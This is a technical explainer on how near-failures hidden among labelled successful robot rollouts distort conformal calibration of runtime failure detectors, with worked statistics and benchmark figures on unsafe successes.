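# Near-failures hidden among the successful rollouts used to calibrate robot failure detectors

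## What a failure detector calibrated on successful rollouts promises

A learned robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and joint readings into the robot's next movements. Engineers often train one by imitation, where people steer the robot through a task many times and the network learns to copy them. The policy can work well for an afternoon and then drop an object because the lighting has changed. Roboticists call one complete attempt at a task a rollout. A runtime failure detector runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm during the rollout, ideally early enough for a person or a fallback program to step in.

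Most detectors compute a failure score at every step of the rollout, with higher scores meaning stronger signs of failure, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Failed rollouts would help set that threshold, but collecting them can damage the robot, and no collection covers all the ways a task can go wrong. Many engineers therefore use only successful rollouts and set the threshold so that few of them would cross it. With conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating thresholds, this approach guarantees an upper limit on the rate of false alarms.

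The guarantee depends on what counts as a success. A success label normally records only whether the robot met the task goal. A robot arm that rams the shelf, nearly drops the cup and then sets it down in the right place gets the same label as one that places the cup smoothly. The first rollout is a near-failure, meaning it met the goal but only after recovering from a dangerous event or violating a safety requirement. A clean success meets the goal and also satisfies the written requirements for how the robot should meet it. When the successes used to set the threshold include near-failures, the guarantee still holds for one kind of future rollout but may fail for another.

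### A detector that needs no failures

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a detector of this kind called FAIL-Detect. They tested it on simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on a two-armed robot that had to fold a towel or wipe up a spill. Their policies use image features and the robot's current state to generate a sequence of actions for the next several steps. The robot executes the first part of the sequence, and the policy then generates a new one. Because the policy samples its actions at random from a learned distribution, the same starting scene can end in success in one rollout and failure in another.

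The score that worked most consistently in Xu and colleagues' tests, logpZO, measures how unfamiliar an observation is. They train a second network on observations from successful demonstrations to transform an observation O into a vector Z that looks like a draw from standard Gaussian noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce longer vectors than familiar ones, so the squared length, ‖Z‖², serves as the failure score. In the nut task, the score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper.

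A score like this tracks danger only indirectly. It rises when the scene stops resembling the demonstrations, which often happens as a task goes wrong but can also happen for harmless reasons. A robot can also do something unsafe in a scene that looks ordinary. Averaged over the tasks, the best FAIL-Detect score reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot.

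FAIL-Detect raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful rollouts, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Its threshold varies during the rollout. Several other detectors use a constant threshold, which is easier to understand and rests on the same statistical argument.

### From the calibration set to a threshold

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the constant-threshold rule in full, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

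1. Finish training the failure score, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the policy and keep n rollouts that carry the success label. These form the calibration set.
3. For each of the n rollouts, take the maximum failure score it reached at any step. Call these maxima M₁, …, Mₙ.
4. Sort the maxima from smallest to largest.
5. Compute the rank k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold q is the k-th smallest maximum. If k is larger than n, the set is too small for the target, and the rule sets q to infinity, so that no alarm ever sounds.
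6. During a new rollout, raise an alarm the first time the score exceeds q.

Step 3 uses each rollout's maximum score because a rollout may contain hundreds of steps, and each could trigger a false alarm. A separate 5% limit at every step would let false alarms accumulate over the rollout. A constant threshold triggers an alarm somewhere in the rollout exactly when the maximum score exceeds it, so that one score is enough to tell whether an alarm occurred.

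With 199 labelled successes in the calibration set and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈0.95 × 200⌉ = 190. The threshold q is therefore the 190th smallest of the 199 maxima, and nine calibration rollouts lie above it. Its value depends on the scores near the top of the list, while the other rollouts matter only because they lie below it. Halving the lowest hundred scores, for example, would not change the threshold.

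Statisticians often express the same rule as a conformal p-value. In the version that Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, use, where higher scores are more suspicious, a new rollout with maximum score Mₙ₊₁ receives

p = (1 + number of calibration maxima at least as large as Mₙ₊₁) / (n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α. Suppose six of the 199 calibration rollouts scored at least as high as the new one. Then p = 7/200 = 0.035, and the alarm sounds. With fourteen such rollouts p would be 15/200 = 0.075, and the robot would carry on. The two rules always agree, because p falls to 0.05 or below exactly when at most nine calibration maxima match or exceed the new score, which means that the new score has passed the 190th. At runtime one can compute p from the highest score so far. That running maximum never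 decreases, so p never increases, and a rollout that has triggered the alarm cannot later drop back out of the alarm region.

### Why the false-alarm rate stays at or below α

The argument assumes for now that all 199 calibration rollouts are clean successes and that the new rollout will be one too. It also requires the 200 rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing their scores. Independent rollouts of the same policy on the same robot are exchangeable if their tasks and starting positions are drawn in the same way.

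When all 200 maxima are ranked, the new rollout's maximum is equally likely to occupy any position, because the new rollout differs from the others only in having come last. (Ties can be broken at random.) It triggers an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, so the probability of an alarm is 10/200, or exactly 5%. For other values of n, the rounding in step 5 can push the rate slightly below α, but without ties the shortfall is at most 1/(n+1), a standard result that Bashari and colleagues restate. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the procedure as a permutation test, which checks whether the new data point could have swapped places with the old ones.

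The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score, so it holds even for a detector that produces random numbers. The guarantee therefore bounds false alarms but not missed failures. Bounding missed failures would require failed rollouts for calibration, as Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

Exchangeability is easy to lose. If engineers train the score on the same rollouts they later use for calibration, those rollouts will tend to look more familiar than new ones, and the threshold may be too low. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), Römer, Kobras and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires separate data for training and calibration, but they used one dataset for both and report that this worked well in their experiments. Changing the task causes a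 bigger problem. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated a constant threshold in 14 simulated runs at a range of target rates. On tasks the detector had never seen, the threshold kept to its target in at most 21% of the runs.

Even on familiar tasks it did so in only 57 to 71% of the runs. This does not necessarily mean that the guarantee was broken. The 5% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected, and the rate for a particular set can be higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines this limitation at length. With 199 clean successes and continuous scores, the false-alarm rate from a single threshold varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. An operator who calibrates once and then deploys the detector for a year gets one draw from that distribution for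 the whole year. The test rollouts add their own sampling noise, so a measured rate somewhat above 5% is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

### Which future successes the guarantee covers

Real calibration sets may contain near-failures. They may also contain false successes, which are rollouts labeled successful although the robot did not meet the goal. The contamination rate, ε, is the share of the calibration set that is not clean successes. The 199 rollouts then come from a mixture, with a fraction 1−ε from the distribution of clean successes and a fraction ε from all other rollouts labeled successful.

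The ranking argument survives this change, provided the new rollout comes from the same mixture. If the operator picks a future rollout at random from everything that will carry the success label, good and bad together, it is still equally likely to take any of the 200 positions. Hence

P(Mₙ₊₁ > q | the new rollout comes from everything labelled successful) ≤ α,

with no condition on ε. Half of the calibration set could be near-failures and the inequality would hold.

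Most operators want something else. They want a robot that is working properly to be left alone:

P(Mₙ₊₁ > q | the new rollout is a clean success) ≤ α.

The probability on the left is the false-alarm rate, and the ranking argument does not limit it to α once the calibration set is a mixture, because knowing that the new rollout is clean breaks the symmetry. Near-failures may rank mostly near the top of the list, which makes a clean rollout less likely than the others to land there, or mostly near the bottom, which makes it more likely. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this distinction for conformal prediction in general, where the usual guarantee applies to future points from the contaminated mixture but not when the future point is clean. In the 199-rollout example, the 5% becomes an average of the alarm rates for clean successes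 and for the rest, weighted 1−ε and ε, and the first inequality does not determine how the alarms divide between them.

Robotics papers generally prove the first inequality. Agia's version covers a test rollout drawn from the same distribution as the successes in the calibration set, and Römer and colleagues' covers a new successful rollout of the same kind as those used for calibration. Both are correct, but a reader who takes "success" to mean "nothing went wrong" will read more into them than the proofs support.

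Whether near-failures contaminate the calibration set depends on which inequality the operator needs. If a robot drops soft toys into padded bins and a bump does no harm, only reaching the goal matters. A rollout with a bump then belongs in the set like any other, and an alarm on it would be a needless interruption. In a kitchen with people in it, the detector might be there precisely to catch such a bump. A useful warning would then count as an error under the first inequality, which treats alarms on near-failures and alarms on clean successes alike.

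The towel-folding experiments of Xu and colleagues show how the choice arises in practice. They crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and the policy often failed under these conditions. In difficult hardware settings like this one, thresholds calibrated on successes from normal conditions flagged most rollouts, at times including nearly all the successful ones. The flagged successes count as false alarms under the success label. But Xu and colleagues also observed that successes in these settings were often slow and jerky, with higher scores than normal successes, and suggested that perhaps they should count as failures. Their alternative was to calibrate on successes from the changed setting, which treats slow and jerky rollouts as normal behaviour. That is sound if the goal is the first inequality, but doubtful if it is the second.

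Another detector, *FailureSpot* (2026), labels the steps between a deviation and the recovery as failing but counts the whole rollout as a success, and it uses successful rollouts to set its threshold. Training on these labels raises the score during the deviation. A recovered rollout in the calibration set is therefore likely to have a high maximum score, close to the values that determine the threshold.

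The first inequality requires only labels that are applied the same way before and after deployment. The second is not well defined until someone writes down what counts as a clean success for the task.

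## Defining a clean success and counting the labelled successes that fall short

The rollouts that contaminate a calibration set are recoveries from dangerous events, goals reached by unsafe means, and false successes. All three appear in recent tests of robot policies, and their numbers depend heavily on the tester's criteria.

### Three kinds of contaminating rollout

Recoveries are easy to overlook because the scene looks fine at the end. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial in which a low-cost robot arm put groceries into a box. In one rollout, the packet of butter turned in the gripper's fingers and another object on the table moved. The butter still ended up in the box, and the rollout counted as a success.

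Other rollouts do harm on the way and never undo it. In one simulated task from *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but the can is holding up a white bottle. A policy that reaches straight for the can makes the bottle fall, yet the success check passes because the can reaches the plate.

The success check itself can produce a false success. An orange released from too high above a plate can touch the plate for long enough to pass the check, then bounce or roll away. Luo and colleagues class this as a hazard that remains after the task. For calibration it is better to call it a false success, since the instruction was to put the orange on the plate and the plate ends up empty. To catch such cases, their simulation keeps running for five seconds after the check passes, with the robot frozen. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*,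 end a rollout as successful only once the goal has held for ten consecutive steps. If nobody ran such a check during recording, someone has to work out the true outcome later from sensor data.

A false success is a labelling error whatever the operator thinks about safety. The other two kinds depend on what the written requirements forbid.

### Writing requirements as limits on measured quantities

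Fan and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. They ran these policies on existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks or their success checks, and recorded extra signals such as contact forces and object positions. They then scored each recording against up to eight requirements, which they call clauses.

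| Clause | Measured quantity | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm–furniture contact | Force between the arm or gripper and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Object–furniture contact | Force between the held object and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Peak contact | Largest force over all recorded contacts | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Bystander displacement | Distance another object has moved from its starting place | 5 mm | Touching versus pushing |
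| Transport tilt | Change in the held object's orientation while lifted | 15° | Spilling or tipping |
| Grasp slip | Downward slip while the gripper touches the object | 2 cm | Slip before an obvious drop |
| Joint torque | Largest torque at any arm joint | 87 N·m | Rating of the Franka Panda arm |
| Self-collision | Contact between parts of the arm | None | Shape of the arm |

Each clause is a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Besides a verdict, the formula yields a signed robustness margin, which is the distance between the measured quantity and its limit. For a quantity s(t) that must stay below a limit τ, the margin at time t is

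r(t) = τ − s(t),

and the margin for the whole rollout is the smallest value that r(t) takes:

ρ = min over t of r(t).

If the contact force limit is 200 N, a rollout whose force peaks at 150 N has a margin of +50 N, a peak of 201 N gives −1 N, and a peak of 500 N gives −300 N. A rollout satisfies the task's requirements if its smallest margin over all applicable clauses is zero or higher.

A reviewer learns more from a margin than from a verdict. A small change in the limit or a small force-sensor error would flip the labels of rollouts at −1 N and +1 N, but a rollout at −300 N is unsafe under any reasonable limit.

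Raw margins in newtons cannot be compared with margins in millimetres, so Fan and colleagues also rescale each violation. They choose a second, clearly severe value for each measured quantity, 400 N for contact force and 10 mm for displacement, and compute

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |severe value − limit|).

A 201 N contact then has a depth of 0.005, a 300 N contact has a depth of 0.5, and any contact of 400 N or more has a depth of 1. An engineer can use the scale to sort a calibration set by its worst violations, regardless of which clause they broke. Violations of equal depth may not be equally harmful, because the severe values are partly a matter of convention.

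The limits need to come from a source outside the data. Fan and colleagues fixed theirs before they evaluated any policy. If they had set the force limit at a policy's own 95th percentile of contact force, about 5% of its rollouts would have exceeded it, however rough or gentle the policy was. Their sources are still imperfect. The 200 N limit is a stand-in, because it comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work next to people, and the simulated scenes contain no people.

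The hard part of adding a clause is justifying its limit. A ninth clause, on twisting loads at points of contact, took fewer than ninety lines of code, and scoring 600 stored rollouts with the whole set of clauses took 1.3 seconds. But the only available limit came from the rating of the arm's joints, which is a poor guide to loads at a point of contact, so Fan and colleagues left the clause out of their results. They also left out speed, acceleration and jerk, because their recordings lacked the context needed to link rough motion to a known risk, such as the distance to people or the stopping distance. Anyone who wants to exclude the slow, jerky towel folds that Xu and colleagues observed has the same problem.

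### Deciding when a clause applies

Some tasks can't be completed without violating a clause. Sliding a bottle into a wine rack, for example, takes a tilt of about 60°, so a 15° limit would mark every success at that task as unsafe. Fan and colleagues therefore tag each task, and a clause applies only if the task has all the tags the clause needs and none that rule it out. Three to seven of the eight clauses apply to each task.

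The tags also switch off the tilt clause for an empty bowl or a sealed carton, which cannot spill, and any clause whose signal is missing. The missing-signal rule matters for physical robots because many cannot measure contact force. Recording "no excessive force" for such a robot would treat a missing measurement as evidence of safety.

Tags apply to the whole rollout, which can hide violations. In one task, the robot turns on a stove and then places a pot on it. Turning the knob counts as moving part of the scene, so the displacement clause is off for the whole rollout, even while the arm carries the pot past other objects. Scoring the two phases separately would allow the clause to apply during the second.

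### Yes-or-no rules about the order of events

Some requirements concern the order of events. For example, a robot that has touched raw meat should not touch a clean plate, and it should reach into a cabinet only when the door is fully open. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write such rules in linear temporal logic, which combines yes-or-no statements about each moment with words such as "always", "until" and "eventually". A program checks the recording step by step and reports when the robot breaks a rule.

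Their rule for grasping starts from a simple sentence: whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release. In symbols, with □ for "always" and U for "until", that is

□(grasped → (stable U released)).

This rule makes two kinds of mistake when applied literally. It flags a recording that ends while the robot is still holding the object properly, because the recording contains no release. It may also pass a recording in which the object slides out of the gripper and lands somewhere, because that can look like a release. Huang and colleagues replaced the rule with two. The object must move with the gripper for as long as the robot holds it, and every hold must end in a release that looks deliberate, with the gripper opening or the object already resting on something. They also allow a brief loss of contact if the object never leaves the gripper. Rules like these will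 probably need revising after someone watches the recordings they flag.

The rules of Huang and colleagues have no margins, so a slight breach and a gross one get the same verdict. However, the program logs how long each violation lasts and whether the robot recovers.

The two approaches can also classify the same contact differently. Fan and colleagues flag any recorded contact above 200 N, however short. Huang and colleagues ignore force and flag a forbidden contact only if it lasts longer than 20 recorded frames, or one second. Only the force rule would flag a hard knock that lasts half a second, and only the duration rule would flag an arm that leans lightly on a cupboard for two seconds. Brief knocks are common among the rollouts with excessive force, where the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted one control step (0.05 seconds) on tabletop tasks and four on kitchen tasks.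 Calibrators who want to catch both hard knocks and prolonged light contact need both kinds of rule.

### How many labelled successes are unsafe

A calibration set contains only rollouts labelled successful, so the contamination rate ε corresponds to the share of successes that are unsafe. Papers often report unsafe successes as a share of all rollouts, which is lower whenever some rollouts fail and can mislead when comparing policies as sources of calibration data. On simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa-365 collection, the policy π₀ completed 32.4% of its rollouts, and 12.3% of all its rollouts were unsafe successes. Another policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9%, and 37.7% of all its rollouts were unsafe successes. The share of all rollouts is about three times higher for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, but the share of successes that are unsafe is much closer, at 38% for π₀ and 46% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

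| Source | Policies and tasks | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe successes as a share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, RoboCasa-365 | 9 policies, 18 kinds of kitchen task, 900 rollouts per policy | 38–56% | 12–38% |
| Fan and colleagues, LIBERO | 18 policies, 40 tabletop tasks, 800 rollouts per policy | 20% on average | 18% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | 4 fine-tuned policies, 200 household tasks | 6–21% | 2% for the policy π₀.₅ |
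| Luo and colleagues | 4 policies, 97 tasks with a built-in hazard | 71% | 24% |

All these figures come from simulation, and the 71% can't be assumed to hold for ordinary work, because Luo and colleagues designed every task to have a direct but unsafe route to the goal alongside a safe one. About 87% of successes were unsafe in tasks where the robot first had to deal with a hazard in the starting scene, such as the bottle propped up by the can, compared with about 51% in tasks where the danger lay in the path or contacts during the movement. Adding a general request for safety to the instruction lowered the overall share only from 71% to 70%.

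These policies produced unsafe successes at a rate of 6–21% even though Peng and colleagues had trained them further on 8,000 demonstrations that all completed their tasks without violating the written requirements.

Averages across tasks hide large differences. In one kitchen task, which has the robot move an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy that Fan and colleagues tested broke a clause. In one other task, no successful rollout of any policy did. A 100% violation rate may mean that the policies are careless or that the clause forbids something the task needs, and the rate alone doesn't show which. An engineer who pools several tasks into one calibration set should count violations separately for each task, because a few tasks may account for most of the successes that broke a clause.

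Choosing easy starting positions will not always remove unsafe successes. Fan and colleagues ran π₀.₅ 1,600 times on ten tasks that involve moving a bowl. It succeeded 1,577 times, and 202 of those successes (12.8%) were unsafe, almost always because the robot pushed another object more than 5 mm. On the task with the most unsafe successes, the team tried 20 starting positions eight times each, and 19 of them produced both safe and unsafe successes.

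Huang and colleagues instead divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied, such as each new grasp. In successful rollouts, this gives 0.007 to 0.041 violations per occasion, depending on the policy and the simulator. These rates cannot be used as ε or compared directly with the percentages in the table, because a single rollout contains many occasions. With a risk of 0.03 on each of ten independent occasions, the chance of at least one violation would be 26%. The true share of rollouts with a violation is probably lower, because violations tend to cluster in the same rollouts.

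Their figures also show that success does not reliably mean lower risk. For most groups of tasks, successful rollouts had fewer violations per occasion than rollouts overall. For plating and serving food, they had more, at about 0.10 compared with 0.06 overall. On those tasks, the policies seem to reach the goal partly through unsafe contact.

### How much the counts depend on the limits

Fan and colleagues re-scored the same rollouts under different limits. The table gives the unsafe share of successes, averaged over policies.

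| Limits | RoboCasa-365 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 19.6% |
| Force limit 100 N | 71.1% | 37.2% |
| Force limit 500 N | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| Displacement limit 50 mm | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| Tilt limit 30° | 41.2% | 18.6% |
| Force 500 N, displacement 50 mm, tilt 30°, torque 176 N·m | 19.0% | 2.4% |

The unsafe share on kitchen tasks moves from 19% to 71% without any change in the robots' behaviour. The force limit accounts for most of this difference. It is also the least reliable limit, because the simulator computes contact once per step and can distort the size of a short impact. When Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps, the number of force violations fell by 64% on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Under this rule, between 26% and 46% of successes on RoboCasa-365 were still unsafe.

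They conclude that moderate changes to the limits leave the ranking of policies largely intact, which is reassuring for someone choosing the safest policy. But someone calibrating a failure detector has one policy and needs the absolute share of its labelled successes that fall short of clean, and that share does change with the limits.

Fan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested π₀, π₀.₅, two versions of the policy GR00T and a policy called RLDX-1 on short kitchen tasks from the same collection, but they applied different requirements. Under the force, displacement and tilt limits, 52% of all rollouts contained a violation, compared with 12% under the temporal rules. The two studies may have used different trained versions of the policies and different scenes, but the fourfold gap more likely comes from the requirements, especially the decision to ignore contacts shorter than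 a second.

Human checks support the claim that the programs apply the rules accurately, but they don't test whether the rules are right. Reviewers watched 240 of Luo and colleagues' rollouts without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with 96% of the violations the program reported, and the program caught 99% of the violations they saw. Huang and colleagues had a person inspect all 81 violations that their program found in human demonstrations, plus 19 cases it had passed, and the person confirmed all 100 verdicts. This second check is weaker because the reviewer could see the program's reasoning, and because 19 passed cases are too few to show how many violations the program misses.

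Evidence from physical robots is limited. In their grocery trial, Fan and colleagues ran 40 rollouts of a policy called SmolVLA, ten for each of four items. The arm had no usable force sensing, so one author judged two clauses from video: whether another object visibly moved, and whether the item slipped or fell before its intended release. Four of the 26 successes (15%) were unsafe, and in all four the item slipped or dropped but still ended up in the box. With so few rollouts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 34%. Scoring the missing force clauses could have raised the count of unsafe successes but not lowered it.

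Peng and colleagues ran three policies in matched settings in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, with 30 rollouts per setting in each. Success rates in simulation and on the robot were closely correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). Some of this disagreement may come from the method, because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones and a human operator judged safety on the real robot. Even so, a violation rate from simulation is poor evidence about the rate on a particular robot, so learning ε requires labelling a sample of that robot's own successes. How much a given ε affects the false-alarm guarantee also depends on the failure scores of the unsafe rollouts, which none of these studies reports.

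### Whether recoveries count as normal operation

Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether the calibration set should include a rollout in which the gripper loses its hold on a packet, closes again and finishes the task.

The case for keeping a recovered rollout is that correcting small errors is part of what a good policy does. If such recoveries happen in one rollout in ten and the detector flags them all, an operator who runs 100 rollouts a day gets ten interruptions for problems the robot was about to solve by itself. People who see many needless alarms may start to ignore them. Skilled humans don't avoid every incident either. In the demonstrations that Huang and colleagues examined, people steering the robot sometimes clipped furniture or set objects down hard. Huang and colleagues' rules already allow contacts of up to a second and a grip that flickers. *FailureSpot* similarly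 counts a recovered rollout as a success.

The argument for removing a rollout with a recovered slip is that a runtime detector has to decide whether to raise an alarm during the slip, before the outcome is known. If the calibration set contains many recovered slips with high failure scores, the threshold rises above those scores, and the detector raises no alarm for slips in general, including those that end in failure.

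In the grocery trial, the robot lifted the item in 28 rollouts. The item did not slip in 22 of them, and all 22 succeeded. In the other six it slipped or fell early, and two of those failed. An alarm at every slip would have caught both failures but also interrupted four successful rollouts. In the larger simulated data of Fan and colleagues, 58% of failed rollouts broke a clause, compared with 22% of successful ones. Violations are clearly a warning sign, although many failures occur without a violation.

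Both arguments are sound, and which one wins depends on costs. Let p be the chance that an event of this kind ends in failure if nobody steps in, H the cost of a failure that an intervention could still prevent, and C the cost of an interruption. An alarm is worth having when

p × H > C.

With p = 2/6, as in the grocery trial, an alarm at each slip is worthwhile if a preventable failure does more than three times the harm of an interruption. That is probably true of a dropped glass of hot tea but not of a dropped packet of butter. H should include only harm that an alarm can avert. A collision that lasts a twentieth of a second is over before anyone can react, so the purpose of an alarm there is to have someone check for damage before the robot continues.

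This suggests a rule: before calibration, an engineer can ask, for each kind of event, whether the operator would want an alarm when it happens, without knowing how the rollout will end. If so, any rollout that contains the event is a near-failure, even if the robot recovers. Otherwise, the recovery is benign and the rollout stays in the calibration set as a clean success. The engineer can skip this question for harm that the robot does not undo, such as the fallen bottle, once the requirements forbid it.

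The written requirements should state the answer as a limit that two people would apply the same way. For the groceries, it might read: "A slip of less than 2 cm that the robot corrects is normal. A longer slip, or any drop before the gripper is over the box, is a near-failure, wherever the item ends up." Trying the wording on a few recordings will expose rules that give wrong labels, like the literal grasp rule.

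The engineer should do all this before looking at the failure scores, because someone who can see which rollouts raise the threshold will be tempted to choose a definition that excludes them. Recording recoveries, unsafe successes and false successes under separate labels also helps, because if the operator later decides that corrected slips are normal, the engineer can restore those rollouts without reviewing the whole set again.

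## How far contamination shifts the false-alarm rate

In the 199-rollout example, the 5% alarm rate is an average over clean successes and near-failures. If more than 5% of near-failures trigger an alarm, fewer than 5% of clean successes do, and vice versa. The size of the shift depends on how many near-failures the calibration set contains and how high they score. False successes affect the threshold in the same way, so the calculations below use "near-failures" for both.

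### The rate in a large calibration set

With a contamination rate of ε, let a be the share of clean successes whose maximum score exceeds the threshold q, and d the share of near-failures whose maximum score does. In a very large calibration set, the rule places q so that a share α of all labelled successes lies above it. Some of those are clean and some are near-failures:

(1−ε)a + εd = α.

Solving for a gives the false-alarm rate:

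a = (α − εd) / (1−ε).

Subtracting α from both sides shows the direction of the shift:

a − α = ε(α − d) / (1−ε).

The false-alarm rate falls below the target α when the fraction of near-failures above the threshold is greater than α, and rises above the target when that fraction is smaller. Suppose α = 0.05 and near-failures make up a fraction ε = 0.20 of the calibration set. The false-alarm rate is then 2.5% if 15% of near-failures exceed the threshold, and 6% if only 1% do. Contamination does not change the rate if near-failures exceed the threshold as often as clean successes do.

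The limits follow from the extreme values of d. If no near-failure exceeds the threshold, a reaches its highest value, α/(1−ε). At the other extreme, near-failures score higher than every clean success. If ε is no larger than α, they all fit above the threshold, so d = 1 and a = (α−ε)/(1−ε). If ε is larger than α, near-failures fill all the room above the threshold and some remain below it. Then d = α/ε and a = 0. Together,

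max(0, (α−ε)/(1−ε)) ≤ a ≤ α/(1−ε).

The table gives these limits for α = 0.05. The last three contamination rates are close to those measured in the grocery trial, the simulated tabletop tasks and the simulated kitchen tasks.

| Contamination rate ε | Lowest false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Largest possible share of near-failures that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 100% |
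| 15% | 0% | 5.9% | 33% |
| 20% | 0% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 45% | 0% | 9.1% | 11% |

Low contamination rates can increase false alarms only slightly. Even at ε = 20%, the possible increase is 1.3 percentage points, less than the false-alarm rate's standard deviation of about 1.5 points across sets of 199 clean successes. At ε = 45%, the rate can nearly double, which an operator would notice.

Contamination can reduce the detection rate much more than it shifts the false-alarm rate. Suppose 45% of the calibration rollouts are near-failures and the score separates them perfectly from clean successes. The detector could in principle flag every near-failure and no clean success, but when calibrated on this set it flags only 11% of near-failures. Its operator sees no false alarms and may conclude that the detector works well.

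### Lost detections when near-failures score high

The formula for a contains d, the share of near-failures that score above the contaminated threshold. An engineer cannot substitute the share that a clean threshold would flag, because contamination moves the threshold and so changes d. Calculating the contaminated threshold and d requires the score distributions.

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the maximum scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for clean successes, 2 for near-failures and 3 for failed rollouts. The target false-alarm rate is 5%.

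| Contamination rate ε | Threshold | Clean successes flagged | Near-failures flagged | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 5.0% | 64% | 91% |
| 3% | 1.83 | 3.4% | 57% | 88% |
| 10% | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% | 77% |
| 45% | 3.22 | 0.06% | 11% | 41% |

The last column matters even to an operator who does not care about near-failures. The detector misses 9% of the failures when the calibration set is clean and more than half with 45% contamination, even though the failed rollouts and the score are the same in every row.

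The threshold can rise further than this. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, calculated exactly how far contamination can move a conformal threshold in a large sample. They studied regression, where a higher threshold means a wider prediction interval, but the calculation depends only on the scores. While ε is below α, the threshold stays between two fixed points of the clean score distribution, which correspond to the two limits on a. Once ε reaches α, the lower bound remains but there is no upper bound. Near-failures can then account for every score above the threshold, so the threshold can rise as high as their scores do.

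For a 5% false-alarm target, this breakdown point is a contamination rate of 5%. The unsafe share of successes was above 5% in every case in the earlier table. Near-failures will not always score high enough to cause a large shift, but the calibration rule does not prevent one.

Experiments outside robotics show that the loss can be large. Clarkson and colleagues calibrated an image classifier to output a set of possible labels, aiming to leave out the true label 10% of the time. With correct labels in the calibration data, it met the target with about 1.5 labels per set. When 40% of the labels used for training and calibration were wrong, it left out the true label only 1% of the time, but its sets averaged about 5.5 of the ten possible labels. Sets that large are not very useful, like a detector that almost never sounds an alarm.

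Zhang and colleagues also contaminated four regression datasets, for example by shifting the responses or making them noisier. The threshold rose in every example for which they show the score distributions. This is weak evidence about robots, because shifts and extra noise tend to produce large errors and therefore high scores, while a near-failure may not get an unusual score from a failure detector.

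### Counting places in the 199-rollout example

Suppose 179 of the 199 calibration rollouts are clean successes and 20 are near-failures, and the near-failures have the 20 highest maximum scores. The threshold is still the 190th smallest maximum score. Clean successes fill ranks 1 to 179, so the threshold is the 11th lowest near-failure score. Ten near-failures lie between the highest clean success and the threshold, and nine lie above the threshold.

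If near-failures always score higher than clean successes, a new clean success never triggers an alarm. A new near-failure is equally likely to take any of the 21 positions among the near-failures, and ten of those are above the threshold, so it triggers an alarm with probability 10/21, or 48%. If the engineer had calibrated on the 179 clean successes alone, the threshold would have been the 171st smallest of their scores. The false-alarm rate would have been 9/180, exactly 5%, and every near-failure would have triggered an alarm.

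The same kind of count works for any arrangement of scores. As before, a new clean success triggers an alarm if it lands in the top ten of all 200 rollouts. Let J be the number of near-failures in the top ten. The other 10 − J places belong to clean successes, of which there are now 180, and each of the 180 is equally likely to hold one of these places. Hence

false-alarm rate = (10 − E[J]) / 180,

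where E[J] is the average of J over all the calibration sets that could have arisen.

| Average number of near-failures in the top ten | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0% |

The break-even value is one because near-failures make up 20 of the 200 rollouts, so their proportional share of the top ten is one place. Each additional near-failure in the top ten displaces a clean success.

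Bashari and colleagues prove a closely related result for a calibration set with n₀ clean points and n₁ outliers, where both numbers are fixed. In their Lemma 2.2, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀+1)) × (1 − α − E[F̂₁(q)]),

where F̂₁(q) is the share of the calibration outliers that score at or below the threshold. Let d̂ = 1 − F̂₁(q) be the share above it. The bound then becomes

α − (n₁/(n₀+1)) × (E[d̂] − α).

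The bound has the same form as the large-sample result. It falls below α when, on average, more than a fraction α of the near-failures lie above the threshold.

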